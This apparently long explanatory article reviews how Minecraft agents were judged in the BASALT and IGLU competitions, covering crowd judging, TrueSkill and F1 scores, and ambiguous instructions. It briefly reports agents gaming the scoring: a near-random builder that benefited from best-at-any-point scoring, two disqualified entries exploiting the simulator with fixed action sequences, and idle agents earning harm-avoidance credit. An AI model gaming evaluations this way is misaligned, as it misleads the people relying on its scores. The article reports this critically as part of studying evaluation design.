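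A shortage of comparisons may not fully explain the mismatch. The public ratings on FindCave ran from 21.0 to 34.1, most with an uncertainty of 1.2 to 1.4, so at face value the volunteers had clearly separated the best agents from the worst. The contractors' ratings for the same task all fell within 1.7 points of each other. TrueSkill may have greatly understated the uncertainty, or the volunteers may have picked winners where the contractors would have called a draw. In the second case, more votes from the same volunteers would not have fixed the leaderboard.

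BASALT received 271 submissions, compared with 1,190 for MineRL Diamond, and only about five teams used their own method instead of adapting the baseline. The organisers suspected that the poor feedback was one reason for the modest turnout, and recommended that future competitions either make the public leaderboard accurate or remove it.

### The prize for human-like behaviour

KAIROS also won a separate $500 prize for the agent that judges found most human-like, even though much of its behaviour was scripted.

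The team's own experiment gives some idea of why. Goecks and colleagues asked seven people to compare videos of four kinds of player: the KAIROS agent, a version that explored at random instead of using the learned navigation, a behavioural cloning agent, and the human players from the competition's demonstrations. For each pair, the judges said which had best completed the task, which was fastest and which was more human-like. The 268 completed forms produced these TrueSkill ratings, most with an uncertainty between 1.4 and 2.3:

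| Player | Best, all tasks | Human-like, all tasks | Best, waterfall | Fastest, waterfall | Human-like, waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.3 | 20.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 21.3 |
| KAIROS with random exploration | 24.2 | 26.0 | 23.2 | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| KAIROS | 25.5 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| Human players | 32.6 | 36.4 | 24.4 | 18.9 | 26.5 |

The agent trained only to copy people seemed the least human. Unlike both KAIROS versions, it had no scripted routine for escaping from water and other obstacles, and Goecks and colleagues attribute the result to this. An agent that stays stuck in a lake doesn't look much like a person, even if it copies each small movement well.

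The judges' answers about human-likeness were also close to their answers about quality. On three of the four tasks they ranked the players in the same order on both, and on FindCave the only difference was between two agents almost tied for quality. Judges may see competence as human, or their answer to one question may have influenced the next, since all three questions were on the same form. They did separate quality from speed on the waterfall task, where they rated the human players second for quality but third for speed because people spent longer looking for a good spot.

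The learned navigation made little measurable difference to overall quality. Replacing it with random exploration lowered the rating by 1.3 points, less than the uncertainty in either rating, and the random version did better on BuildVillageHouse. Most of KAIROS's advantage over behavioural cloning therefore seems to have come from the classifier and the hand-written steps.

Judges preferred KAIROS to the human players in 70 percent of direct comparisons on the waterfall task. But the 268 forms were spread over four tasks and six pairings, so that figure comes from only about ten comparisons. The human recordings were also a weak standard, since the players were not always able or willing to do the task as described.

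## BASALT 2022: crowd judges, human players and separate criteria

The 2022 competition used the same four tasks, but teams could now start from an agent that already knew how to play Minecraft. A crowd of online workers replaced the small group of contractors as judges. They answered more questions about each pair of videos and had to explain their choices. The organisers also ranked two human players and an agent that acted at random, so the scores show how far the best agents were from a skilled player and from no skill.

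### A pretrained player

The organisers built their new baseline from VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft by imitating people. One version of VPT could obtain a diamond, which takes a long series of mining and crafting steps, in 20 percent of attempts. The organisers fine-tuned VPT separately for each task, training it further on human demonstrations with behavioural cloning.

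Teams also had far more demonstrations than the 40 to 80 per task of 2021. Milani and colleagues count 13,128 attempts, from 778 at BuildVillageHouse to 5,466 at FindCave, most of them by contractors earning $20 an hour. (The organisers' report on the competition puts the total at over 600 hours, but the 26 million recorded frames, at 20 per second, come to 361.)

Nobody checked all of these recordings for success. Milani and colleagues instead count a demonstration as successful if the player chose to end the episode rather than dying or running out of time, and 95 percent pass. This rule counts one FindCave episode as a success even though the player ended it in under two seconds, probably by a misclick. It also counts 67 episodes as failures because another player found caves but kept exploring without ending the episode. Such cases are rare, but an automatic check can be wrong even for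 a task as simple as finding a cave.

VPT changed which differences between agents the judges had to assess. According to Milani and colleagues, all the 2022 agents could navigate the world, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions were coherent. Fine-tuning alone did not make an agent's actions coherent. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the competition, describes the fine-tuned VPT agent as limited by its short memory on the waterfall, pen and house tasks. The waterfall task, for example, requires an agent to move away and photograph the waterfall after making it, which is hard if the agent no longer remembers pouring the water.

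### Sixty-five judges at five minutes a comparison

The organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Judges needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of 99 percent and a pass on a short Minecraft test, which asked, for example, what a bed is for and which creatures can hurt the player. Passing meant getting 65 percent of the tick boxes right. Someone ticking at random would get about half right, so the test probably kept out people who had never played, but it did not select experts.

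For each comparison, the judge watched two videos side by side, answered several specific questions, gave an overall verdict and wrote a reason of at least 100 characters. The organisers read the reasons and removed 417 answers, about 12 percent, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid answers from 65 people. Around ten of them gave more than 100 answers each, but the most active supplied only a tenth of the total.

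Milani and colleagues found the written reasons very helpful for filtering and recommend them for future competitions. The reasons work well against carelessness but do much less about bias, because a judge who watches closely and is impressed by the wrong thing can still write a good reason.

The judging ran from November 2022 to January 2023 and cost $14,849, or $4.87 per valid answer. The total comes to about $870 for each of the 17 players in the ranking, well above the $100 per entry that the organisers had estimated for 2021. Part of the cost came from overestimating how long each comparison would take. The organisers paid $3.75 per comparison, expecting 15 minutes of work at $15 an hour. Judges took about five minutes on average, so they earned nearly $44 an hour.

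Five minutes is a short time to compare two videos. A waterfall episode can last five minutes and a house episode twelve, and an agent that never ends its episode uses all of that time. The average house comparison took just over six minutes, including the questions and the written reason. When both agents ran to the time limit, the judge must have watched the videos together, sped them up or skipped ahead. A judge watching this way could probably see whether there was a house at the end, but would less reliably notice something brief, such as the agent hitting a villager on the way.

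The MakeWaterfall form also wrongly told judges that players still took their picture by throwing a snowball, when in 2022 they pressed the ESCAPE key. A separate question asked whether the video ended with the player looking at its own waterfall, so most judges presumably worked out what counted as taking the picture.

### Why there were fewer draws

Draws made up 28 percent of the answers on FindCave, 31 percent on MakeWaterfall and 44 percent on each of the two village tasks. Across all four tasks, 37 percent of answers were draws, compared with about 80 percent in 2021. A draw gives little information about which of two agents is better, so the organisers collected extra answers for the village tasks.

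Draws may have become less common because the agents improved, since two competent attempts usually differ in more ways than two very poor ones. Milani and colleagues report better performance, but they warn that the change of judges may explain the difference. Contractors and Mechanical Turk workers may disagree about when two videos are equally good. The specific questions may also have reduced draws, because a judge who has just decided that one player chose the better spot for a waterfall already has a reason to prefer that player.

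The list of competitors also changed, with human players and a random agent added for reference. Matches between a skilled person and a struggling agent are rarely draws, and the same is presumably true of matches between a decent agent and one that presses random keys. Seventeen players make 136 possible pairs, 45 of which include a person or the random agent. If judges had seen every pair equally often and never called a draw in those 45, the draw rate among the remaining pairs would have been about 56 percent. The new reference players could therefore account for much of the fall from 80 percent, though probably not all of it. The rest could come from changes in the agents, the judges or the form, but these effects can't be separated using the published totals.

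### Scores with people on the scale

The table gives the normalised TrueSkill scores for the reference players and some of the 11 teams on the final leaderboard.

| Player | FindCave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
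| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(The text of the organisers' report gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09. This matches neither the average of its four scores, 0.73, nor their sum, 2.91.)

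Both human players beat every agent on every task. On average, GoUp, the winning agent, covered about 40 percent of the distance from the baseline to the midpoint between the two players. It covered 60 percent on the waterfall and 56 percent on the house, but only 18 percent on the animal pen and 28 percent on FindCave, even though FindCave is the easiest task for people, who typically need about a minute.

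The two human players were both members of the team that published the dataset, so they knew the tasks and presumably had a good idea of what judges would look for. An ordinary player would probably have scored lower. The two players' scores also differed by 0.58 on FindCave, more than the gap between GoUp and the baseline on the animal pen.

Adding people to the ranking also moved its zero point. In 2021, zero was the average of 11 agents. The 2022 figures are consistent with zero being the average of all 17 players, including the two people. Their high scores raise that average, so the other 15 players would average about −0.31. The baseline's score of −0.32 was therefore about typical for a machine that year.

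### GoUp's scripts and KAIROS's human feedback

GoUp won with a mixture of learned parts and hand-written code. The team noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a suitable place or object, and then does something there.

GoUp used VPT, fine-tuned on the FindCave demonstrations, for walking. To find places and animals, the team trained image detectors on frames from the demonstration videos that it had labelled by hand. It used 10,000 images of caves and holes, 4,000 of animals, 10,000 for recognising flat ground and 1,750 for recognising mountain tops. The team used scripts for most of the rest.

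To build a house, the agent first uses a classifier to find ground that looks flat. A script then tests whether it is flat by making the agent take a few actions and comparing the images before and after. If the ground is uneven, the agent digs or places blocks to level it, and if that fails, it tries elsewhere. On flat ground, it runs fixed sequences of actions to build pillars, walls and doors. Between steps, the code finds straight lines in the image and uses them to correct the direction the agent is facing.

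This is close to KAIROS's winning design from 2021. In 2022, KAIROS instead followed the organisers' aim of adapting a pretrained model with human feedback. Its method, Preference-Based IQ-Learning, builds on the inverse Q-learning that obsidian used the year before. The agent practises in Minecraft, people compare pairs of videos of its attempts, and their answers train a reward model attached to VPT. The agent's Q-values are then trained both to make the demonstrators' actions look like good choices and to predict high totals of the learned reward. Two penalties keep the agent close to the demonstrations and stop it from changing too much in one update.

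The judges ranked KAIROS ninth of the 11 teams, slightly below the baseline. A shortage of feedback may be one reason. The rules allowed ten hours of it, or two and a half per task. Human players took 84 seconds on average to make a waterfall and photograph it. If people watched whole attempts of that length, one after the other, they could compare only about 50 pairs in two and a half hours. The simulated robot's backflip had taken 900 comparisons of much shorter clips. Training was also limited to four days on a single graphics card, which is little for a model that has to practise in the game.

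Each of the competition's five advisers gave a $1,000 research prize to the team they found most interesting. They read a description of each method, watched a video of the agent and could look up its score. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt, and one chose KAIROS. KABasalt, which had also set out to train a reward model on human preferences, came last on the leaderboard. Two of the three chosen teams scored below a baseline that the organisers had provided.

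The organisers see this as a tension between a fairly objective ranking and a subjective sense of what is interesting. They could have banned scripts instead, but they would then have had to enforce a line between allowed and forbidden methods. Neither group was wrong, because they were answering different questions. Judges who saw only videos could tell that GoUp's house was better than KAIROS's, but not which method would do better on a fifth task for which nobody had written a script.

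The second and third teams' approaches fall between the two extremes. UniTeam's agent uses VPT's internal representation of recent frames to find the moment in the demonstrations most similar to its current situation, then copies what the person did next. It searches again when the two situations have diverged too far, or after 128 steps (about six seconds). This worked best on FindCave, where UniTeam scored higher than GoUp. Finding a cave is mostly walking and looking, so a copied action is rarely far wrong, whereas copied building actions fail if the agent is standing one block to the left of where the person stood. The voggite team improved the baseline by giving more weight in training to rare but important actions, such as emptying the bucket, and by scripting some changes of behaviour to follow them.

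### What the separate questions add

BEDD, the dataset that Milani and colleagues published in 2023, contains all the valid judgements from the competition, together with the videos and demonstrations. The judgements include an overall verdict, a written reason and answers to specific questions. Some are yes-or-no questions about each player, and others are about which of the two players did better.

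| Task | Yes or no for each player | Which player did better |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Found and entered a cave | Speed of finding a cave, efficient movement, searching new areas, going to likely areas, noticing caves, ending at the right time, seeming human |
| MakeWaterfall | Made a waterfall; ended the video looking at it | Efficient movement, location, picture, seeming human |
| Animal pen | Harmed the village; enclosed a space; penned two animals of one kind; penned only one kind; included a gate; built next to a house | Location, searching for animals, penning them, seeming human |
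| House | Harmed the village | Location, resemblance to a house, avoiding stray blocks, right kinds of block, matching the village style, looks, seeming human |

With the overall verdict, each comparison supplies between seven and eleven answers, and the dataset has 27,905 in all.

The most useful finding is that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate close to that of the two people but did clearly worse on everything else, including where it put the waterfall and how good a picture it took. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent had made a waterfall would have rated GoUp almost as good as a person. The overall ranking put it roughly halfway between the baseline and the people, but the team could not have learned from that what to work on. The pattern fits how the agent worked. A script can pour water on a mountain top once a classifier has recognised it, but a good view depends on the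 particular hillside, and no fixed sequence of steps will find one every time.

The answers suggest a different weakness on FindCave. GoUp often failed to find a cave, but judges thought it searched sensibly and went to places where caves were likely. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector was the main limitation. That is plausible, but some of these questions require judges to guess at causes. A judge can see on video that an agent walked past a cave, but can't easily tell whether it failed to notice the cave or noticed it and failed to turn.

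The results for individual criteria also rest on less evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. Milani and colleagues calculated them from 394 comparisons among only six players: the two human players, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. Each player therefore appeared in roughly 33 comparisons per task. That is enough to show a large gap, such as the one between GoUp's pictures and a person's, but probably not enough to rank UniTeam and the baseline on a single criterion.

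The list of questions leaves some things out. The waterfall is supposed to be beautiful, but the questions cover only its location and the picture. None covers whether a player finished a house or gave the tour that the task requires. These things still count towards the overall verdict, which is a good reason to keep that verdict alongside the specific questions. Researchers could also use the dataset to estimate how much each criterion contributes to the verdict, such as how much the picture counts in the 682 waterfall judgements.

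The judges' written reasons give a sense of how they decided. One judge of the waterfall task wrote that the player on the left could not even climb the mountain, while the one on the right had not finished the task but at least knew how to move around. This counted as a win for the agent on the right, just as making a waterfall would have. A judge of the house task preferred a player who had built a house, though from the wrong blocks. A judge of the animal pen task noted that the losing player had done nothing and "still behaved like a bot". Judges were supposed to consider how human a player seemed as a separate question, but this judge gave it as a reason for the overall choice.

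Milani and colleagues also had software classify the tone of each reason as positive, neutral or negative. Reasons for comparisons involving one of the people were positive about 92 percent of the time, against 74 percent for GoUp and 63 percent for the random agent. Tone separated people from machines but did not differ significantly between any two machines, even though GoUp and the random agent were far apart in the rankings. One problem is that each reason describes two players, so praise for the random agent's opponent makes the random agent's comparisons look positive too.

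### Avoiding harm by doing nothing

Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check whether the judges' answers make sense. The agent should do badly on every question except the one about not harming the village, where it should do well.

Harming a village takes some skill. A player has to aim at a block and keep hitting it until it breaks to damage a house, or get an animal out of its pen and lead it away to steal it. An agent that switches between actions many times a second will seldom manage either, so judges report that it did no harm, and an agent that stood still throughout would do even better on this criterion.

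A harm score alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent is careful. Suppose one agent builds a good house in nine out of ten villages and damages a farm in one of them, while another stands still in all ten. The second gets a perfect harm score without showing any restraint, because it never did anything that could cause damage. Agents may score worse on harm as they become more capable. GoUp levels the ground before it builds, and an agent that digs near houses has many more chances to break something than one that cannot dig.

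An average over all the criteria would make this worse, since it would give the idle agent points for doing no harm. The original task description avoids the problem by requiring the player to build a house *without* harming the village, so an agent that builds nothing fails. A benchmark can do the same by reporting how often an agent both finished the task and did no harm, or by comparing harm only between attempts that achieved something. BEDD allows this for the animal pen task, which has five yes-or-no questions about what the player built. It is harder for the house task, which has no question about completion.

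Asking about harm separately is still useful, because a judge may reasonably prefer a player that built an attractive house and trampled some crops to one that built nothing. The overall verdict then records only the win, so the separate answer about harm is needed to show that the winner broke a rule.

### Later agents on the same tasks

A team can place a new agent in the 2022 ranking by running it in the same worlds (11 for each task) and paying judges to compare its videos with the recordings in BEDD. Under the benchmark's rules, people must do the final evaluation.

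As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an evaluation of a newer agent. Two later papers on UniTeam's method, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) and *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), do report human-judged scores. They rename the agent S-BC and ZIP respectively, but the ranking is the competition's own, and ZIP's scores are UniTeam's from 2022. The 2023 paper describes the ranking as a combination of success and human-likeness. The organisers mention only which agent completed the task better, and they are probably right, since they calculated the scores. GoUp's 0.73, from judgements that ended in January 2023, therefore appears to be the highest average that human judges have given a machine in the 2022 ranking.

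Mirror is the newest agent to attempt the tasks. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it without a reward function or any record of human actions, as described in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. One part of Mirror is a video model, trained on videos of people playing, that generates a short video of what should happen next. The other part predicts which key presses and mouse movements would produce that outcome. It learns by trying to follow the generated videos in the game and observing what its actions do. After five hours of play, Mirror could find a cave in most worlds and make a waterfall in some.

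Ryu and colleagues used the 2022 worlds but not human comparisons. To be fair to all the agents, they applied objective criteria. FindCave counts as a success if the agent enters a cave or ravine. MakeWaterfall counts if the agent pours the water and has the waterfall in view when the episode ends. They applied the same criteria to the recordings of the 2022 agents from BEDD, which gives these success rates:

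| Player | FindCave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| GoUp (2022) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam (2022) | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT with behavioural cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror (2026) | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded human actions (2026) | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |

Mirror is the best agent so far at finding caves, and the first to make waterfalls without a scripted step for pouring the water. It has not overtaken GoUp on the full set of tasks. The version without recorded actions ties with GoUp on the waterfall, and neither version completed a pen or a house. The samples are also small. A 36 percent success rate means four successes in 11 worlds, which is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 69 percent.

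Ryu and colleagues scored videos from the collection that the crowd had judged, so their success rates can be compared with the crowd's scores. On both measures, UniTeam was better than GoUp at finding caves, and GoUp was the best of the 2022 agents at everything else. The measures differ on how close GoUp came to human players. By success rate, it was almost as good as a person at building a house, succeeding in ten of eleven worlds. The crowd's scores placed it less than halfway from zero to the human average on that task. The difference presumably comes from the fuzzy parts of the task, such as the style of the house and where it stood.

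The waterfall recordings also help to explain GoUp's poor pictures. Ryu and colleagues observe that the agent would pour its water and then freeze once it was underwater, because its script had no step for getting out. The judges in 2022 recognised that it had made a waterfall, but it could not photograph it well from underwater. Mirror had learned from human play how to get out of the water.

Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as varied and similar to those that people make. Their success criterion does not test this, since a trickle down a dirt bank scores the same as a cascade off a cliff. Human judges could test it for roughly $1,750, based on $4.87 per comparison and about 360 comparisons, the number each player took part in for the 2022 ranking.

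## IGLU: building from a partner's instructions

BASALT gives every agent the same written task, and judges decide how well each one did. In IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding), a partner tells the agent what to build. Each task has a target structure of coloured blocks, so a program can score the result by comparing it with the target. The instructions are often ambiguous because people leave out a colour, a position or a direction. Researchers from Microsoft, the University of Amsterdam and other institutions ran IGLU competitions at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. In both years they also had people compare the best builders, so the automatic scores can be checked against human preferences.

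### The architect and the builder

The game comes from *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019). One player, the architect, sees a target structure and describes it in a text chat. The other, the builder, cannot see the target and builds a copy from the descriptions. The architect can move around and watch the work but cannot touch the blocks. The builder has 120 blocks, 20 in each of six colours, and a building zone 11 blocks long, 11 wide and 9 high. The copy counts as correct wherever it stands in the zone and whichever way it faces.

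The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus consists of 509 games played by forty student volunteers. The 150 target structures had 23.5 blocks on average, and a typical game took eight or nine minutes. The players completed every structure, though often after some confusion. Architects said things like "two more in the same direction", which makes sense only to someone who remembers the last few moves. One described a shape as "a heart that looks diseased". Builders asked whether a shape was flat, or guessed what the architect had in mind and kept building.

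Whether an instruction is clear can also depend on who reads it. In Minecraft, a player can make a block float by attaching it to another block and then removing the other block. More than half of the targets contained floating blocks. Narayan-Chen and colleagues note that "build a floating yellow block" is enough for an experienced player but not necessarily for a beginner.

They also trained models to play the architect. Three people who knew the game rated the architect's next line in 100 situations recreated from real games. They judged the human architect's line fully correct in 89 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the best model and 14 percent for a simpler one that had no information about the blocks. BLEU, an automatic score based on the words and phrases a line shares with the human original, barely separated the two models. Its single-word version gave them 15.7 and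 15.3.

### Scoring a structure with F1

A finished structure is easier to score than a sentence. In 2022 the IGLU organisers used the F1 score, which compares the blocks an agent added or removed with the changes that the task required:

precision = correct changes / all changes the agent made

recall = correct changes / all changes required

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' report on that year, gives the example "stack four yellow blocks, one atop the other". Suppose the agent stacks three correctly and puts the fourth on the ground beside them. Three of its four changes are right, so precision is 3/4. It has made three of the four required changes, so recall is also 3/4, and F1 is 0.75. The table compares this with other attempts.

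| What the agent builds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks right, one wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three blocks right, then stops | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All four right, plus two extra blocks | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A perfect stack, but in blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A perfect yellow stack, one square to the side | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

An agent that stops early scores higher than one that misplaces the last block, although the architect has an incomplete stack either way. The blue stack scores zero, though many people would consider it closer to the request than three yellow blocks and a misplaced one.

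The score in the last row depends on whether the program requires exact positions. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which describes the data and tools from the competitions, gives an algorithm that first finds the alignment at which the agent's changes best overlap with the target, so the shifted stack scores 1. (The algorithm swaps the usual names of precision and recall, but this doesn't affect F1.) Ignoring position is sensible if the architect only asked for a stack, but much less so if the architect asked for it at the northern edge and the agent built it in the middle.

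To get an overall score, the organisers averaged F1 across tasks, weighting each task by the number of blocks that had to change. A task with twenty changes therefore counted five times as much as the yellow stack.

### Instructions with several good readings

F1 scoring treats only one result as correct. Mohanty and colleagues list some instructions that people found unclear, including one that asks for four blocks in a horizontal row to the east of the highest block but doesn't give a colour. If the person who wrote it had used blue blocks, a builder that chooses yellow would score 0, the same as a builder that does nothing. All six colours fit the instruction equally well, but a builder that picks one at random will match the target only one time in six, so its score mostly measures luck.

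The same problem affects models tested on the original Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. A model reads the conversation so far and predicts what the builder will do next, and an F1 score measures how closely the prediction matches what the human builder did. Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024) object in *Nebula* that this treats vague instructions as precise and one person's response as the only correct one, which limits how high any model can score. The human builders also made mistakes, and a model can lose points for not reproducing them, as Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation*. Their best model, GPT-4, had an F1 of 0.39, but some of the actions counted against it were not really errors.

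In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how common these cases are. Their annotators checked all 1,616 test items and found 418 (26 percent) in which it was unclear what the builder should do next, including some in which the architect had given no new instruction. The researchers removed these items and 43 others in which the human builder had made a mistake that could not be corrected, which left 1,155. In 84 of those, the instruction was clear about the structure but not its position or orientation. This happens mainly at the start of a game, when there is nothing to build next to. For these 84 items only, the new score moves and turns the model's structure to fit the human one as closely as possible. This is more careful than realigning every structure, because a builder still loses points for ignoring a position that the architect specified.

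On the cleaned test, Jayannavar and colleagues' best model reached an F1 of 0.53, about 0.06 above the previous best. They found that spatial reasoning was the main weakness, so the task remained hard even with better scoring.

Removing unclear items makes the score fairer but narrows what the test measures. In many of those items, a good builder would have waited or asked a question. A test of whether an agent does what its partner wants should include such items and give the agent credit for handling them well.

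### 2021: a nearly random builder wins

The organisers first planned to use people's scores to decide the final results. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the top three agents in each task would play with at least five people in double-blind trials, and that those people would score them. The organisers planned three tasks, in which an agent would play the architect, a "silent" builder that cannot ask questions, or an interactive builder that can. They postponed the interactive builder task because it was too difficult.

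Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) report the results of the 2021 competition in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*. No team beat Narayan-Chen and colleagues' baseline on the architect task. The silent builder task attracted 37 registered participants and 96 submissions. The winning team, Hybrid Intelligence, had a completion rate of 0.365, and the runner-up, NeuroAI, had 0.34. The completion rate is 1 minus the normalised number of differences between the built structure and the target.

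Hybrid Intelligence had entered an agent that acted at random, except that it usually chose blocks in the colours a classifier had picked out from the conversation. NeuroAI's far more elaborate agent predicted the target structure from the conversation and used a trained network to decide how to build it.

The scoring helped the random agent because the organisers took each agent's best score at any point in an episode, not its score at the end. An agent that keeps adding and removing blocks passes through many structures, and it could keep the credit for a lucky one even after destroying it. *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022), the proposal for the next competition, acknowledges that this favoured random behaviour. From then on, the organisers scored only the final structure and let the agent decide when to stop.

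Human judges also preferred the random agent. Three judges read instructions from the dialogues, watched pairs of videos without knowing which agent was which, and voted for the one that had responded better. They did not play with the agents themselves. Hybrid Intelligence received 88 percent of the votes on average. The organisers took this as confirmation of the automatic result, and it does rule out the scoring rule as the only reason for the win. The most likely explanation is that judges noticed colour, because a block of the wrong colour is obvious at a glance, while a misplaced block of the right colour can look like a reasonable attempt. The votes only rank the agents, so they don't show that either could follow an instruction.

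### 2022: winners by automatic score

For the second competition, the organisers built a much faster simulator and a baseline that could attempt structures it had not seen in training. They also replaced the architect task with one about asking questions. Fifty-four teams took part, and 15 of them were active in the building task.

The organisers chose the winners by automatic score. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, people would interact with the best builders afterwards to see whether the scores matched human views. The judges' opinions therefore could not change who won, although the proposal for 2022 had described human evaluation as the final evaluation of the contestants' agents.

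The best builder, Brain Agent from the team Happy Iglu, reached an F1 of 0.254, compared with 0.150 for the baseline. This is a large relative improvement, but the score is still low. On the yellow stack, an agent that placed one block correctly and three wrongly would get 0.25.

The second-place entry, which scored 0.178, shows that a better score on one part of a system may do little for the whole. The baseline first translates the architect's words into simple commands, such as putting one yellow block above another, and a separate network then moves the agent and places the blocks. When the team FelipeB replaced the translator, BLEU for the translated commands rose from 0.3 to 0.95, close to the maximum, but F1 for the finished structures rose by only 0.028. The BLEU gain was probably inflated, because the translator was checked partly on altered copies of its training examples.

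Two other teams lost their places for exploiting the simulator. Their agents moved to a corner of the limited area and then placed blocks through a fixed series of actions, ignoring what they could see. The corner presumably gave each agent a known starting point from which its code could work out every position. Because F1 counts only blocks, these agents would have received full credit, so the organisers needed a separate rule against this method.

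### When should a builder ask?

The new task about questions needed examples of unclear instructions. To collect them, the organisers gave a worker on Mechanical Turk a partly built structure and one minute to change it. The worker then described the changes so that someone else could repeat them. A second worker either followed the description or marked it as unclear and asked a question. Mohanty and colleagues report that workers marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (13 percent) as unclear. Most of the questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which existing blocks to change. One instruction, for example, was to destroy two purple blocks, and the second worker asked which two.

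Teams had to predict whether an instruction needed a clarifying question and, if so, pick the right one from a list that people had written. The score for the first part is the average of two F1 scores, one for clear instructions and one for unclear ones, so a model can't do well by never asking. A model that called every instruction clear would be right 87 percent of the time but would score only 0.47. The second part uses mean reciprocal rank. For each instruction, a model gets 1 if it ranks the right question first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The score is the average of these values.

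| Team | When to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| craftsmanfly (1st) | 0.751 | 0.596 |
| try1try (2nd) | 0.766 | 0.592 |
| FelipeB (3rd) | 0.761 | 0.550 |
| Baseline | 0.732 | 0.341 |

The winner had the lowest of the three scores for deciding when to ask. The organisers grouped teams into bands by that score, such as 0.75 to 0.85, and ranked teams within each band by how well they chose questions. This was a sensible way to avoid giving weight to tiny differences, though a team at 0.749 would have fallen into a lower band.

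The teams improved far more at choosing a question than at deciding when one was necessary. One reason may be that people disagree on when to ask. Mohanty and colleagues had three annotators reassess 100 randomly chosen instructions, and their agreement was only "fair", which usually means a score of about 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An instruction that one person found clear often seemed ambiguous to another, and people who agreed that something was missing could still ask about different things.

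The 13 percent therefore depends partly on which worker read which instruction. A model's score for when to ask measures how well it predicts that worker's reaction, and another worker might have reacted differently. The gap of 0.015 between craftsmanfly and try1try probably means nothing. The test of what to ask has a similar weakness, since it treats the question one worker asked as the right one, even if another question on the list would have been just as useful.

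When an instruction is unclear, judges can disagree about whether an agent followed its partner's intent. If the agent asks which purple blocks to destroy, one judge may think the answer is obvious and mark it down for wasting time, while another may praise it for being careful. If it guesses instead, the first judge may see a mistake where the second sees a reasonable interpretation. Having the person who gave the instruction judge the result, as in the Playhouse, removes some of this uncertainty. But because that person knows what they meant, they may not notice that they left out a detail, and may blame the agent for missing it.

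### Live games with the 2022 builders

After the 2022 competition, the organisers tested three builders in live games: Brain Agent, FelipeB's agent (called MHB-Pegasus) and the baseline (MHB). To run the games, they built Greenlands, a platform that connects a person and an agent through a Minecraft server. The judges, recruited on Mechanical Turk, played the architect.

A judge joins a game and sees the target structure on one side and the agent in its building zone on the other. The zone is marked with compass directions, so the judge can say "north" instead of "to your left". The judge types an instruction and ends the turn. The agent then receives the whole conversation and the current state of the blocks, and acts until it decides to stop or runs out of steps. The two take turns until the judge declares the structure complete or gives up on the agent.

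Each judge played two games with the same starting blocks and target, but with a different agent in each. The order was random, and the judge knew the agents only as Agent 1 and Agent 2. Afterwards the judge had to say which agent was better, with no option of a draw, and comment on the behaviour of each. Mohanty and colleagues collected 45 of these pairs of games.

| Agent | F1 | Wins | Against Brain Agent | Against MHB-Pegasus | Against MHB |
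|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 (57%) | – | 10–7 | 7–6 |
| MHB (baseline) | 0.150 | 15 of 28 (54%) | 6–7 | 9–6 | – |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 (41%) | 7–10 | – | 6–9 |

The human judges' ranking matched the F1 ranking only in first place, which went to Brain Agent. The judges preferred the baseline to MHB-Pegasus, although MHB-Pegasus had the higher F1. Mohanty and colleagues still write that the results suggest a correlation between human preferences and the automatic scores, but they warn that the results may not generalise.

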